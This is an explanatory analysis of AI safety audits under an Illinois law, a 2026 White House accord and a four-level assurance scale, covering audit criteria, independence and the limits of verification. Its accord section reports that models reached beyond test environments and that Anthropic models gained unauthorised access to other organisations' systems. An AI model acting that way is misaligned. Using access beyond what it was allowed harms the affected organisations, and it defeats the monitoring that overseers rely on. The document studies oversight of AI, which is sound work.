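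#### The start in 2028

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so an auditor starting then would have no period of required compliance to examine.

The Act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer that hires a firm in autumn 2028 to audit most of that year might not publish anything until 2029.

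The requirement could also change before then. Illinois will designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow instead, provided they include incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as its own.

### Can an auditor give an opinion on "substantially complied"?

The word "substantially" is vague, but an auditor could reasonably define substantial compliance as the absence of any material deviation and state that definition in the report. CPAs already give opinions on whether a company complied with specified requirements "in all material respects", and the Act tells the auditor to describe "material deviations".

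Auditors routinely judge whether a deviation is material. Suppose a developer releases 20 models in a year and publishes one of the required reports two days late. Few readers would care. If it instead skipped the risk assessment for its most capable model, the deviation would plainly be material, even though the other 19 models were in order.

A CPA could give this opinion only in an assertion-based examination, in which the developer's management would have to assert that it had complied with the law. The profession's rules don't allow a review or a direct examination of legal compliance.

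What matters more is whether the requirements of Section 10 are suitable criteria. They vary a great deal.

| Requirement in Section 10 | Could two auditors reach the same result? |
|---|---|
| Publish a material change to the framework within 30 days | Yes, by comparing dates, once they agree on what is material |
| Publish a report with or before each new model | Yes, although they may disagree about which updates count as "substantially modified" |
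| Describe the approach to ten subjects | Mostly, but only on whether the description is there |
| Follow the framework | Only if the developer wrote it precisely |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Often not, because nobody may know the true risk |

In the fourth row, which matters most, the developer sets its own test. An auditor can examine a specific promise, such as one that at least three outside biologists will try to get the model's help with a listed set of weapons tasks before every release, and that the developer will withhold the model if any of them succeeds at more than two tasks. If a developer instead promises to "evaluate biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards", it will easily achieve substantial compliance, and an auditor may have no suitable criteria for deciding otherwise.

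SOC 2 has the same weakness, but Illinois partly addresses it by requiring developers to publish their frameworks and describe in them how they set and apply their danger thresholds. Anyone can compare the two promises above and see which is vaguer, but the auditor doesn't have to. A reader who goes straight to the conclusion will see that both companies "substantially complied".

I think an auditor could give a useful opinion under this law by limiting it to the requirements with dates, documents and precise commitments, and listing separately in the report the commitments too vague to examine. That list would put pressure on developers to write better frameworks. The Act seems to call for a single answer, so the attorney general could help by saying early on that an auditor may split the report this way.

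The Act sets no criteria for the detailed assessment of internal controls, so the auditor will have to borrow criteria from elsewhere or persuade the developer to write them.

### The White House accord

Six large companies have promised to hire outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any company to do so. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the signing followed disclosures by three of the companies that their models had reached beyond test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

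The two-page document describes four layers of controls and audits. The outline in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) stays close to its wording:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes problems.
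- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies use a similar arrangement for their finances. It is sensible because an outside auditor who reports to independent directors is harder to silence than one who reports to the manager whose controls are being audited.

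The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms similarly: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories did acknowledge that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

#### The deadlines

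The accord had no dates until December. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to a timetable, which the White House published on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
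| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

(Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the December list names SpaceX.)

Oddly, each company will hire an auditor a month before it has to have the standards it would be audited against. The auditor can use that month to plan, and might persuade the company not to adopt standards too vague to examine. But a CPA can't accept an examination until suitable criteria exist, so a contract signed on December 31 could be for advice or a readiness check, with the actual audit to follow. A firm that helps write the standards and then examines the company against them will be judging its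 own work.

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that nothing requires the auditors to finish by a certain date. None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor by December 6. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract for an audit that reports in 2028, or by asking the firm that audits its accounts to do a little extra work.

#### Qualifications and independence

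Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argued in November that the accord leaves out what makes an assessment credible, because it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, runs some tests and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped design the controls, or if the main risks were outside the scope, customers could take the report to mean far more than it does. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality, with lighter expectations for smaller developers.

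Schellman sells this kind of assurance, as the article discloses, and it certified Anthropic, one of the six signatories, under ISO/IEC 42001. It would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still sound, because readers can check it by comparing the accord with the Illinois Act, which addresses all three subjects, though not thoroughly. Desai also grants that assurance experience doesn't by itself qualify a firm to assess every part of an AI system.

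The missing definitions could still come from the industry. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have long had such a body. It can fine members and expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body with similar powers could require qualified auditors and common criteria. Without such powers, the six companies would write the rules for their own auditors, and any company that disliked the rules could leave.

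The accord also doesn't seem to qualify as a substitute for the Illinois audit. For a substitute, Illinois asks for federal requirements on both serious incident reporting and outside audits, and the accord's four layers include no duty to report incidents to the government.

### Four levels of assurance

Hiring an external auditor could mean two weeks of testing or two years of inspection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The levels describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can justify, which depends largely on what the auditors are allowed to see and how long they have.

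| Level | Access | Duration | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ability to test particular systems, and some non-public information | Weeks | How those systems did on the tests, taking much of what the company says on trust |
| 2 | Much more internal information, including documents and staff | Months | Whether the company's practices, as well as its systems, match its claims, with less reliance on its word |
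| 3 | Enough to look for things the company might be hiding | Much longer than a single audit | That serious deception by the company is unlikely |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | Continuous | Enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty |

Level 1 roughly matches the best work outside testers already do for the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier developers, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They don't think Levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

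The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. If a developer says it tested whether each new model could help with biological weapons, a Level 1 auditor might repeat one of those tests on the released model and accept the rest of the claim. At Level 2, the auditor could read the test records and interview the people who ran the tests. At Level 3, the auditor would also look for models the developer never mentioned, perhaps by comparing the developer's list of models with the computing power it had used. A dishonest developer could get through Level 1 quite easily, and probably through Level 2 if enough of its staff cooperated.

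The Illinois audit resembles Level 2 in giving the auditor a right to all necessary materials and in assessing internal controls. But the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or require the model tests that are normal at Level 1. An auditor could use this access to reach Level 2, but could also meet the Act's requirements by reading the framework, checking the publication dates and sampling some meeting minutes.

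The scale also measures only how confident a reader can be in the auditor's answer. An auditor with Level 2 access could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer followed a framework, even if that framework contained nothing useful.

The accord doesn't commit the companies to any of the levels. Its wording about controls "operating as intended" would suit a Level 2 audit, since an auditor would need records and staff to check whether they are. But the accord doesn't guarantee access to either, so a company could hire an evaluator to run two weeks of tests and reasonably claim to have met its commitment. If the companies publish their contracts with the auditors, or even a summary, the most important details will be what the auditors may see and for how long.

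Both the Act and the accord fall well short of Level 3. Illinois makes it illegal to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it also lets the developer stop the auditor from taking notes, which makes it hard for the auditor to detect a lie.
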